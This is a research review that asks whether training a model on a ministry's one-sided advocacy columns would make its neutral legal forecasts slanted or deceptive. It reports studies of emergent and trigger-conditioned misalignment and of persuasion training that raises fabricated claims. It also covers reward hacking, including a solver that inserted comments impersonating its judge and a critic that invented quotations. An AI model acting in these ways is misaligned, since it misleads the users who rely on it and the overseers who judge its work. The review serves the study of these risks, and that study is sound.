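Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, training most of them more than once. GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the open models did so consistently, both with more than 200 billion weights. At the last saved point before misalignment appeared, the affected models had already learned 93 percent of the coding task on average, so Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the misalignment to training for too long.

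Training on bad medical advice, however, made all 12 models misaligned. This happened, on average, when they had learned only 39 percent of the task, and none could learn 90 percent of it without becoming misaligned. Zhang and colleagues found something similar with risky financial advice. Misalignment rose as the training error fell, and none of the learning schedules they tried produced a model that learned the advice equally well but behaved clearly better elsewhere.

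Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that the difference comes from how closely the training data resembles the questions the model is later asked. Insecure code has little in common with questions about harm and power, whereas reckless advice to patients is already about harm. If they are right, the ministry is in the worse position, because its columns, which call the closure plainly lawful, cover the same closure, treaty and judges as the adviser's question about whether it is lawful.

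All of these rates depend on which questions the researchers ask and how they score the answers. Domingues and colleagues therefore replaced the single rate with eight separate ones, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (inventing facts). They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 harmful datasets and left out test questions on the subject of the training. Each shift is the rise in bad behaviour as a share of the room it had to rise:

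shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

A model that deceives in 60 percent of test cases before training and 77 percent afterwards has a shift of 0.17 / 0.40, or about 0.43. These are some of their averages over the 13 datasets:

| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Sycophancy | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | 0.730 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 | 0.406 |
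| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 | 0.271 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.003 |

The most susceptible model suffered more than half of the possible damage, and the least susceptible suffered almost none. Susceptibility had no clear relation to model size, which conflicts with Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that larger models suffer more. The two newest models were the least affected, but the fine-tuning method reached fewer parts of Qwen3.8-27B than of the others, which may be why it barely changed. Ministral-3-14B also lost nearly seven points on ability tests, so some of its apparent misbehaviour could be simple error. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once per dataset, so these figures don't account for random variation between training runs.

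Gemma-4-31B's results should worry an adviser because the model deceived noticeably more after training, though it was hardly more sycophantic and invented no more facts. Deception was the largest shift in nine of the 13 datasets. The original eight questions could miss such changes completely. Training on a set of misaligned mathematics answers produced a rate of zero on those questions but a deception shift of 0.31. Schreiber and Goldstein likewise found that misalignment and untruthfulness often occurred separately, with only five of 15 affected training runs showing both. A ministry would therefore learn very little about its trained model's forecasts from a pleasant answer to a question about the model's one wish.

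### Old bird names

Training data can change a model broadly even when it is harmless. In a later paper, Betley and others fine-tuned a model on outdated names for birds, and it began to answer as though it were living in the nineteenth century. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) lists this among known cases of such effects. The persona explanation easily accounts for the bird result, since people who used those names mostly wrote in the 1800s.

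According to the same list, that paper also produced a pro-Israel slant from narrow data. This is the closest result in this literature to the ministry's problem, because the side effect was a slant toward one state. The list doesn't identify which dataset produced the slant or give its size, so it supports little more than the possibility of such a side effect.

These effects also occur outside experiments. Ye and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that a dataset for teaching business skills had made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. They used an automated search to find datasets that look ordinary but have side effects, and collected 6,575 of them. Since they were looking for such datasets, the number doesn't show how often ordinary datasets have side effects. Reading the data is a poor safeguard. When machine-learning researchers tried to pick out the behaviour that a dataset would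 cause, they were right 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A leading language model was right 86 percent of the time. An official who reads all 5,000 columns and finds every fact correct could still miss how training on them would change the model.

### The argument for advocacy

Put together, these findings suggest an argument that advocacy training will damage honest assessment:

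1. Narrow training data can strengthen a persona that affects a model's answers on many subjects.
2. One-sided columns for a state fit a partisan or deceptive persona.
3. Training on such columns will therefore make the model partisan or deceptive when an adviser asks it a neutral question.

The evidence for the first premise is good as long as the premise is worded with "can". The conclusion is worded with "will", which the premises don't justify even if both are true, because susceptibility varies widely between models.

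The second premise needs more care because a villain is a poor fit for the ministry's columns, which mostly contain selected facts and forceful judgments. Columns with invented catch figures would fit him better. More plausible writers are a hired spokesman, who argues the case in public but gives his minister a frank opinion in private, and a true believer, who thinks the closure plainly lawful and tells everyone so. Both would write the same columns, but only the believer would mislead the adviser.

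To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the original model answers as a neutral analyst 90 percent of the time, as a hired spokesman 6 percent and as a true believer 4 percent. The analyst and the spokesman privately put the chance of losing at 60 percent, while the believer puts it at 30, so the average forecast is about 59. The model is then trained on one-sided replies to journalists. If the analyst is only a hundredth as likely as either of the other two to write such a reply, Bayes' rule changes the shares to 8 percent for the analyst, 55 for the spokesman and 37 for the believer. The average forecast falls to 49 because the believer's share has grown, even though the replies were no more typical of the believer than of the spokesman.

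Suppose instead that every training example opens with a request to write the strongest possible defence of the closure. An analyst would also write one-sided text in response to that request, so the columns are no evidence about who is writing, and the shares and the forecast stay the same. Fine-tuning does not literally apply Bayes' rule, but according to the persona explanation, something similar happened in the security course.

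Whether openly commissioned advocacy resembles the insecure code or the lesson therefore depends a good deal on how the ministry writes its examples. Each of the 5,000 examples pairs a journalist's question with a press officer's slanted reply. Without a system prompt that identifies the speaker as a spokesman, the examples are uncomfortably like the insecure code, because someone asks an ordinary question and isn't warned that the answer is slanted. Adding the ministry's instruction to each example would bring them closer to the lesson.

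A newspaper column commissioned by a ministry would still differ from flawed code written for a security course, because the student knows that the code is flawed but the newspaper's reader may not know what the column leaves out. If the model judges the writer by the effect on the eventual audience, the ministry's commission might not make the writer look innocent. An official commission probably wouldn't make the writer look innocent in the case of the covert messaging that US Special Operations Command wants to automate.

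### How well the lesson protects

The security-course control is weaker than it first appeared. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the same educational dataset. When they put cues from the training prompts into their test questions, such as a statement that the task was for educational purposes, the model was significantly misaligned. Nadaf's smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time after training on the educational version, which reverses the original order. Rates this low on one small model don't overturn the GPT-4o result, but they do mean that stating a legitimate purpose does not reliably prevent misalignment in every model.

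In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20 percent were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. Afterwards, the model gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip or wanted to make money quickly. But 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3 percent were when the user wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry. Its score on a standard test of truthfulness, which did not involve fish, had not dropped.

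A neutral question about the arbitration contains many such cues, because it mentions the closure, the treaty and the trawlers, as the columns do. These cues remain even if the adviser leaves out the spokesman's system prompt, since she has to mention the subject to ask about it.

The system prompt used in training also affects how widely a learned behaviour spreads. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained two small models under 15 different system prompts to pick up four habits, including mentioning goblins and confirming users' wrong solutions. They measured how narrow each habit was by subtracting its average rate under other prompts from its rate under the training prompt. Habits learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely. The further a prompt moved the model's activations from their default state, the more the habit was limited to that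 prompt (correlations of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other). These results suggest that advocacy would be less likely to spread if a ministry trained its model under a vivid spokesman prompt than under a general assistant prompt, although none of the four habits was advocacy.

### How far a slant might travel

Suppose advocacy training does strengthen a partisan persona. How much of it would appear outside the columns may depend on which known behaviour it resembles. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice or to be sycophantic, and compared the rate of the behaviour in the trained subject with its rate in others. They found roughly a straight line,

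Φ⁻¹(*p*_other) ≈ *α* + *β* Φ⁻¹(*p*_trained),

where *p* is a rate, *α* and *β* are constants for each pair of subjects, and Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into standard deviations, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. Models of different makes and sizes fell close to the same line. Common adjustments to the training moved a model along the line without lowering it much, so less spread usually meant less learning of the behaviour itself.

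Mukherjee and colleagues found that sycophancy spread to other subjects with almost no loss of strength, while unsafe advice weakened. A model that flattered users in 70 percent of its legal answers, for example, would flatter them in about 70 percent of its financial ones. The study did not test advocacy, but advocacy looks more like sycophancy than like bad medical advice. A model can slant its answer toward one party in almost any dispute, and an adviser who works for that party might like to hear the slanted answer. If the resemblance holds, a model trained to advocate for a state over one closure could also favor that state in border disputes.

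The misaligned models answered inconsistently, so asking the same question repeatedly could reveal the problem. If a ministry's model gave a true believer's forecast in one conversation out of five and an analyst's in the rest, 20 fresh conversations would produce about four forecasts near 30 percent and 16 near 60. An adviser who asked only once would have a one in five chance of getting the believer's forecast and would have no way to tell. But repeating the question would not reveal a slant that moved every answer by the same ten points, and training on deliberately persuasive text might well produce such a slant.

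## What training for persuasion does to accuracy and calibration

Several teams have made models more persuasive, though never on behalf of a state, and some then fact-checked what the models wrote. Other researchers have measured how the more common practice of training models to give answers people prefer affects the models' confidence.

### Talking politics with 77,000 people

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran by far the largest of these experiments. They had 76,977 adults in the UK talk to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and afterwards, and a control group had no such conversation. A language model with web access then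 checked 466,769 factual claims from the conversations and rated 81 percent of them accurate. On a sample, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

The team tried two kinds of persuasion training on a small and a large version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. One was supervised fine-tuning, which trained the models to imitate 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from the first round of the study. The other used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would shift the participant's opinion. At each turn, Llama generated at least 12 candidate replies and the reward model selected the one with the highest predicted effect.

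The reward model's scores determined only which reply the participant saw. They did not change Llama's weights, whereas in reinforcement learning they would have. The two methods had nearly opposite results, given below in percentage points. Without either method, a conversation shifted people's views by 7.3 points.

| Method | Llama's weights | Persuasion | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
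| Imitating persuasive conversations | Changed | +0.26, within chance | +4.89 |
| Reward model picks the reply | Unchanged | +2.32 | −2.22 |

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that optimising a model for persuasion may make it somewhat less truthful. But the method that reduced accuracy added a reward model to Llama without changing Llama's weights. If the legal adviser put her neutral question to the same Llama model without the reward model, she would get the original model's answer. The method that did change the weights trained models to imitate conversations, and it made them more accurate. Many of those conversations were probably by GPT-4o, so the models may have learned its facts as well as its style. However, this training didn't make them noticeably more persuasive, so it doesn't show that a ministry could train a model to be both more persuasive and more accurate.

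The largest losses of accuracy appeared under one instruction and between two versions of GPT-4o. The most persuasive instruction told models to fill their arguments with facts and evidence, and it cut the share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 percent in GPT-4o's March 2025 version. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the one from August 2024, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The two versions have different weights, but OpenAI has not published how it trained them, so the comparison can't show what caused the drop.

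### Running out of facts

These results don't show that false claims persuade better than true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling the large Llama model to use fabricated information. The model's share of inaccurate claims was 2.5 percentage points higher than under the ordinary facts-and-evidence instruction, but the model was no more persuasive. Across the whole study, conversations with more false claims weren't more persuasive either, once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

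The number of factual claims, true or false, did predict persuasion. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where several of the researchers work, offers a possible explanation in *How do AI models persuade?* A model that has to keep producing facts may run out of reliable ones and turn to weaker material.

The study's estimates for the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training fit this explanation. With that combination, the AI made 22.5 factual claims per conversation, 30 percent of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16 percent of them inaccurate. That is about seven false claims and 16 accurate ones, instead of about one false and five accurate.

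If AISI's explanation is right, the falsehoods come from pressure to say more and needn't reflect any change in what the model represents as true. An adviser who asks for a single probability doesn't create that pressure. The ministry could also reduce the falsehoods in its columns by giving the model a file of checked facts and limiting how many claims it makes. AISI's explanation would be less reassuring if the ministry then trained the model on the model's most successful columns without removing the invented claims.

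### Training on whatever wins

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the models' own most successful messages. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from politicians' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They wrote two versions of each message, and 20 simulated readers, all played by GPT-4o mini but with different biographies, gave their thoughts on both and chose one.

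In the simpler of two training methods, El and Zou fine-tuned the model on the version that most readers chose. The other, which they call text feedback, also trained the model to predict the readers' comments. They then had GPT-4o compare new messages with the source material and flag misrepresentation in the sales pitches and disinformation in the other two tasks. These are the results for text feedback, in percent:

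| Task and model | Contests won against the original model | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5 | 0.91 | 1.27 |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0 | 5.70 | 7.23 |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5 | 1.66 | 4.79 |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

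Deception rose in five of the six cases, although El and Zou told the models to stay truthful. One model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention the material before training, but afterwards it promised "soft and flexible silicone", which wasn't in the product description. A ministry's model could invent a figure for fish catches in the same way.

The increases are smaller than the paper's abstract suggests. The 188.6 percent increase it reports in social media disinformation is Qwen's rise from 1.66 to 4.79 percent, while Llama's disinformation fell. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with a rise in disinformation from Qwen under the other training method. Qwen's increase in sales deception is about four more deceptive pitches out of 1,024.

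The reliability of even these figures depends on the simulated readers and the automated judge. In El and Zou's one comparison with real people, human participants shown pairs of sales pitches preferred the trained Llama model's version in 56.2 percent of 925 cases, almost exactly the rate among the simulated readers. This shows that the training produced pitches people like, but not that training on real people's choices would have produced the same deception. El and Zou point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications.

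They also repeated the experiment with simulated readers described by age, education and income instead of biographies. The models again learned to win, and misrepresentation in sales again rose, by an average of 18 percent relative to its starting rate, but election disinformation did not change on average. What a model learns to make up seems to depend on who is reading, so if a ministry trained its model on simulated journalists, the way it described them could affect what the model made up.

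The judge is harder to assess. El and Zou compared its verdicts with human ones on 20 messages for each kind of bad behaviour, and it did well on most kinds. But a check this small can't rule out a false alarm on one message in a hundred, which would be enough to account for all the deception found in Qwen's sales messages before training. A rise after training would still be real if the false-alarm rate stayed constant. But that rate might rise too, because training could make the messages bolder, and the judge may be more likely to flag bold writing.

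### Persuading without being asked

A more basic limitation for the ministry is that both experiments scored what models wrote while trying to persuade, and neither tested the trained models on neutral questions afterwards. El and Zou's models might have given good forecasts of the same elections in which they were misleading the simulated voters.

Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Persuasion*, came closer to the adviser's situation by testing whether a trained model would try to persuade people when nobody had asked it to. They took arguments for claims on uncontroversial topics, removed the 280 that were deliberately deceptive, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the remaining 1,000 or so. Each example had the claim as the user's message and the argument as the reply. Like the ministry's 5,000 replies to journalists, these examples contained one-sided answers with no visible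 request for them.

In the test, a simulated user said that they did not believe some claim, and another language model judged whether the reply tried to talk them into it. These are the percentages of replies that did:

| Kind of claim | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theory | 23 | 59 |
| Harmless opinion | 59 | 72 |
| Undermining human control of AI | 25 | 33 |
| Plainly harmful | 0 | 4 |
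| Controversial | 78 | 77 |

The jump on conspiracy theories is striking because the training data contained neither conspiracy theories nor deliberate deception. Changing the weights also seems to have mattered. When Chang and colleagues instead pushed the original model's activations toward various personas, including one built from examples of persuasion, this did not reliably increase how often the model attempted to persuade.

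Even so, the test doesn't show whether the model came to represent the conspiracy theories as true. The simulated user always began by rejecting the claim, so a model that had merely learned to contradict people would appear to promote conspiracies. In the examples Chang and colleagues print, the trained model tends to open by disagreeing with the user. In one, it told a user who opposed kidnapping and torture that such measures might sometimes be necessary. This could be a habit of arguing rather than a changed belief, and a neutral question, such as "How likely is the state to lose?", might not trigger it.

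The result also comes from one small model, one dataset and an automated judge. It still counts against the simplest version of the role view, because the model showed the habit on subjects far from the training data, without being told to act as an advocate.

It is less clear whether training of this kind makes a model good at persuasion. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained a model on arguments from the same collection, which the AI company Anthropic had published, and had 835 Americans read texts the model wrote. Supervised fine-tuning on the arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations, while further training on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments added nothing. This is nearly the reverse of what Hackenburg and colleagues found. However, Dalmiere and colleagues' participants read texts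 instead of having a conversation, and the model had already been fine-tuned on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing to write persuasively. The ministry therefore can't assume that the method that best protects accuracy will also be the less persuasive one.

### Confidence after preference training

Research on calibration has the opposite limitation, because models are tested on neutral questions after training, but not after training for persuasion. Models that have only learned to predict text are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Training them to follow instructions and please human raters makes their calibration worse even when it makes them more accurate, according to the literature summarised in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026).

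One cause of overconfidence is that raters like confident answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that reward models often give higher scores to confident replies, whether or not they are correct, and that models trained on those scores become overconfident as a result. People who rate columns for persuasiveness would probably favour confidence even more strongly.

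Another cause lies in the mathematics, as *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) explains for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that learns straight from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. DPO replaces the difference in scores in the reward model's formula with *βd*, so that

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*βd*)),

where *d* is how far training has raised the log odds of the model writing A rather than B, and *β* sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. Suppose the ministry's model was equally likely to write "the state will win" and "the state will lose", and raters preferred the first in 60 percent of pairs. With *β* at 0.1, a common setting, the formula matches the raters when *d* is about 4.05. The odds of writing "the state will win" are then 58 to 1, so the model writes it 98 percent of the time. If the ministry had instead used supervised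 fine-tuning on texts of which 60 percent said the state would win, the model would have settled at 60 percent.

DPO measures only the change relative to the original model, so a modest preference among raters can make the model almost certain to write the preferred sentence. With *β* at 1, the same preference would have given that sentence a probability of 60 percent. These are probabilities of writing a sentence, not percentages the model would state when asked.

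*Forward versus Backward* (2026) found a related effect in a model that was asked to check its own reasoning. The model flagged 67.8 percent of its errors before DPO, but 44.7 and 46.3 percent after two versions of the training, even though its answers had become more accurate. Part of the fall may be because the remaining errors were harder to spot. Another explanation, which the paper suggests, is that the training pairs always marked the chosen reply as correct, and the model generalised that confidence to cases where it should have been unsure. The ministry's examples would similarly all present its side of the dispute as correct.

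Preference training doesn't have to damage calibration. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) applied DPO to pairs of replies that made the same claims with different levels of confidence, always preferring the reply whose confidence matched whether the claims were right. This reduced overconfidence about wrong claims. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) also reports better calibration, with no loss of accuracy, from using the model's own confidence in its answers as the reward. Whether training damages calibration therefore seems to depend more on what it rewards than on the method. Training that rewards persuading readers doesn't reward the model for expressing less confidence when the ministry's case is weak.

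This kind of overconfidence doesn't necessarily favor one side. The ministry's model might also become slanted if every confident column used to train it argued for the same side, but none of these studies trained a model that way. Most chatbots have already been through preference training, so some of the overconfidence would be there before the ministry began its own training.

### Training with an opponent

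In the persuasion experiments described so far, only the person being persuaded argued back. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) added an opponent whose role was to argue back. They studied reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting a judge's mistakes rather than by doing the task better. A Gemini model solved mathematics problems, and a weaker Gemini model judged whether each answer was right. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

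When the solver only had to convince the judge, its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to write authoritatively and to insert comments that impersonated the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained these comments. In the other condition, a critic tried to show that each solution was wrong. If six of eight samples from the judge favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. With the critic present, the judge remained reliable for much longer and the solver's accuracy didn't collapse. The solver's peak accuracy was 74.7 percent with a critic, 72.6 percent without one, and 77.3 percent when it was rewarded directly for correct answers.

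A single model, with the same weights, was trained as both solver and critic. As the critic, it learned to attack almost every solution, even when instructed to confirm the correct ones. As the solver, it became more accurate. This supports the role view, because a strong habit of arguing one side in one role did not ruin the model's answers in the other. But the model was also trained as a solver, with rewards for answers that survived criticism. A ministry that trained a model only as a spokesman would have nothing comparable to keep it accurate as an analyst.

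The solver could also choose its answer, and the easiest way to withstand the critic's objections was usually to be right. The ministry's spokesman is more like the critic in that it has an assigned side and can't decide that the closure is unlawful. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution it was attacking and typed its accusations in capitals. Even with the stronger judge, the critic won nearly every contest by writing at length, until the researchers limited its word count.

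Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) did assign sides in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*. Two copies of a model read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it, before a judge that had not seen the story. Over 20 rounds, the researchers kept and modified the prompts that did best, selecting some for winning debates and others for helping the judge find the right answer. The drop in accuracy from old questions to new ones was up to 13.94 points smaller for the prompts selected for winning.

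This is limited evidence against the assumption that pressure to persuade always harms accuracy. Some of the comparisons used only three questions, and in one of the 100-question comparisons, the prompts selected for truth did slightly better. In an example run, prompts that encouraged deception overtook those that encouraged logic in the last two rounds, and Reedi and colleagues advise against selecting for persuasion alone. They changed only the prompts, not the model's weights, so the model's answers to neutral questions without those prompts could not have changed.

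An opponent can help because it changes what the training rewards. Suppose an invented catch figure wins over 4 more readers in a hundred if it goes unchallenged and loses 12 if someone exposes it. Inventing the figure then gains readers on average only if the chance of exposure is below 4 / (4 + 12), or 25 percent. El and Zou's simulated readers saw the messages without the source material, so exposure was unlikely. An opponent with access to the fish surveys, or a judge who had read the file, would make it far more likely. The opponent could also bring up last year's recovery in the fish stock, which would reduce the reward for selective columns.

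Neither would be as effective against the claim "The treaty plainly allows emergency closures", because no survey or document proves it false. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have much more trouble telling sound arguments from merely plausible ones when a question has no checkable answer. A model trained through debate could therefore learn to report every catch figure correctly and still learn to overstate the legal case.

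## Whether a model trained to play a role adopts its beliefs

A model that has learned to overstate the legal case in public may still internally represent that case as weak. An actor can play Charles Darwin for a year without coming to believe in the aether, the invisible substance that Victorian physicists thought carried light. The role view predicts that the fisheries ministry's model will likewise play its role without adopting the beliefs that go with it. Two experiments from 2026 relevant to this prediction had nearly opposite results.

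### Darwin and the aether

Sturgeon and colleagues had models play 15 characters from the past. Ten were real people, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five were types, such as an Athenian chronicler. For each character, they had a language model write 120 false statements the character would have believed and 120 false ones on similar topics the character would have rejected. For example, Darwin would have believed that the aether transmits light, but not that the Sun orbits the Earth. Because both claims are false, a model that came to represent only the first as true would be picking up Darwin's beliefs, not just treating more false statements as true.

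The researchers put the models into character in several ways. The lightest was a system prompt describing the character's period, manner and knowledge. They also placed up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the context window without naming the person. For supervised fine-tuning, they trained the models on 300 in-character answers that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to questions such as "Who are you?"

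The deepest method came from *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025), which had used it to give models personalities ranging from humorous to malevolent. The method starts with a short description of the character's voice and outlook. A second model writes answers that follow this description, and direct preference optimisation teaches the original model to prefer them to its own out-of-character answers. A final round of fine-tuning uses the character's reflections on itself.

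For comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues also tested models with emergent misalignment, in this case after training on bad medical advice.

They measured three things. A truth probe scored false claims on a scale with 0 for false and 1 for true. To test resistance to challenge, they had the model assert a false claim and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked follow-up questions whose answers depended on whether the claim was true. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

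| Training | Shift in probe score | Defended the false claim | Reasoned from the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 in-character answers | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | +0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The 300 answers gave the model a convincing voice but little more. It answered questions about its name, birthplace and era in character 98 percent of the time. But in one exchange that Sturgeon and colleagues quote, the model withdrew its claim about the aether as soon as they challenged it. Still speaking as Darwin, it said he was not a physicist and should not have sounded so certain. When challenged on true statements that the characters would have accepted, however, it defended them 65 percent of the time.

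After the deeper character training, the model defended the characters' false beliefs more than four times as often. Its rate of denying modern truths was 37.5 percentage points higher than the original model's.

The misaligned model had the largest shift in probe score. The 0.28 figure is for statements that deny atrocities or praise the people responsible, while scores for ordinary facts, such as Paris being the capital of France, hardly moved. The 56 and 82 percent figures cover a wider set of false statements, including harmless ones. The model defended all kinds at high rates, so these figures may reflect general stubbornness more than attachment to a villain's views. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that the 300 answers only get a model to play a character it can already imitate, whereas emergent misalignment changes its worldview.

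### How deep a ministry's training would go

The result for the 300 answers is encouraging for the ministry, but a model that backs down when a journalist mentions other experts is no use as a spokesman. The ministry would probably keep training the model until it kept defending its position, which would bring the outcome closer to that of the deeper character training. This further training might also change what the model represents as true, but it might not, since the model could learn to defend its position by practising rebuttals.

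The ministry also has 5,000 examples instead of 300. In a control experiment, Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on answers in the voice of Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician. The probe score for her false beliefs shifted by −0.03 after 4,000 examples and by +0.17 after 7,049. Even then, the model defended only 3 percent of those beliefs, and misaligned models trained on the same number of examples changed much more. This is weak evidence that more examples make a model adopt a role more deeply, because the experiment covered one character and used different training settings from the main experiment. But it is a reason not to count on a shift as small as 0.05.

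The probe scores themselves depend heavily on how the researchers take them. The 0.124 for character training comes from layer 30 of the model and the 0.28 for misalignment from layer 56. The 0.124 is also a difference between two shifts,

(change for claims the character believed) − (change for claims the character rejected),

while the 0.28 is a plain before-and-after change. In chat format, the team's standard probe could not tell true from false at layer 30, but it worked well at layer 56. There, the same subtraction gives +0.20 for character training and −0.03 for the 300 answers, so character training still has the larger effect.

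These figures come from probes that the researchers retrained on each fine-tuned model. With the original model's probe, the result for character training drops to +0.04. If they keep that probe's direction but reset its scale, the result rises to +0.39. Character training probably moved the characters' beliefs toward the true end of the scale, but the size of the shift is uncertain.

### The persona prompt and settled facts

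Sturgeon and colleagues tested the role-trained models with the character's system prompt in place, whereas the adviser would ask her question without one. This difference may not matter much for the 300 answers. If a model told that it is Darwin shifts claims about the aether only 0.05 toward the truth, removing the prompt is unlikely to shift them further.

A model trained to play Darwin well should reason as if the aether exists, so the 70 percent could reflect good acting rather than belief. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a LessWrong post, argues more generally that the field's measures can't distinguish a model that believes a claim from one that is role-playing the belief. Sturgeon and colleagues took some probe readings without the persona prompt, but they averaged them over true and false statements of every kind, so the results can't show whether the readings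 for the characters' own beliefs had changed.

The experiment also used only claims that modern science or history has settled. The instructions for writing the statements excluded anything "debatable even today". Llama's training data presumably included many explanations of why physicists abandoned the aether, and a few hundred answers in Darwin's voice would have to outweigh them to change what the model believes. The data may have included almost nothing about whether a particular fisheries treaty allows emergency closures. Training the model to play a role might therefore change its beliefs about the treaty a lot, even if similar training barely changes its beliefs about the aether.

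### Reactions to a late bus

The other experiment used beliefs that no textbook contradicts. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) drew on psychiatrist Aaron Beck's cognitive model, which underlies cognitive behavioural therapy. Beck held that a single belief about oneself, such as being incapable, shapes what a person notices, how they explain events and whether they try. The researchers chose three pairs of opposing beliefs about oneself: worthless or worthy, unlovable or lovable, and incapable or capable.

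The researchers trained ten open models, with 1.7 billion to 70 billion weights, on about 340 short replies for each belief. Each reply answered a question like "What went through your mind?" with an immediate reaction to an everyday event, such as a late bus. The system prompt told the model it was an ordinary person talking with a counsellor. At most 1.2 percent of the replies contained words that name the belief.

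Clinicians had written a questionnaire of 96 situations, each with six possible replies, one for each belief. The models didn't write anything in this test. For every reply, the researchers calculated

score = (1/*n*) Σ log *p*,

where *n* is the number of word fragments in the reply and *p* is the probability the model gave to each one. Dividing by *n* stops long replies from losing just because they are long. The reply with the highest score counted as the model's choice.

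The main analysis used 60 items on topics the training had not covered, including general statements about oneself, ways of coping and explanations of events. Before training, the models chose each belief in one in six items on average. Afterwards, they chose the trained belief in 31 to 41 percent of items, a rise of 14 to 24 percentage points. Training on neutral replies to the same events had no such effect.

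A change in tone doesn't fully explain the effect either. When a model chose a reply that matched the positive or negative tone of its training, that reply expressed the trained belief about half the time. It would have done so a third of the time if only tone had mattered. The exception was models trained to be unlovable, which moved even further toward worthless than toward unlovable.

Wu and colleagues then ran a test that was missing from the work on historical characters. They repeated the questionnaire with no system prompt, and with one that said only "You are a helpful assistant." Between 44 and 88 percent of the shift toward the trained belief remained.

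The training also affected factual answers. The researchers added an "I don't know" option to questions from a standard test of truthfulness. On questions that both versions of a model answered correctly without that option, the version trained to believe it was incapable gave "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as much probability as the version trained to believe it was capable. For one 8-billion-parameter model, the probabilities were 20.3 and 3.6 percent. Without the option, both versions got about the same number of questions right, so the training left their knowledge intact and changed how often they reported it. Only four of the 343 training replies for the incapable belief contained "I don't know", so the models were probably not just copying the phrase.

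These results don't show that the models represented anything new as true, because Wu and colleagues used no truth probes. Their questionnaire measures the probability a model assigns to sentences, and some of the shift had little to do with the situations. When they subtracted each reply's score after the bare prompt "Say something", the shift in Llama 3.1 8B fell from about 22 points to 6 and no longer favoured the trained belief in particular. The model may mostly have learned to prefer sentences of a certain kind, whatever the question. An adviser would have reason to worry about that too, since a model that generally prefers "the treaty plainly allows it" would also prefer it in her conversation.

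### Which design is closer to advocacy

The two studies disagree partly because they tested different beliefs in different settings.

| | Historical characters | First-person reactions | The ministry's columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Contradicts settled facts | About the speaker, with no settled answer | Contestable legal judgment |
| Speaker in training | A named character | An ordinary person | Up to the ministry |
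| Setting of the test | In character | In and out of character | Out of character |
| What the test measured | Probe score, defence, later reasoning | Choice of reply, unrelated tasks | Forecast of the ruling |

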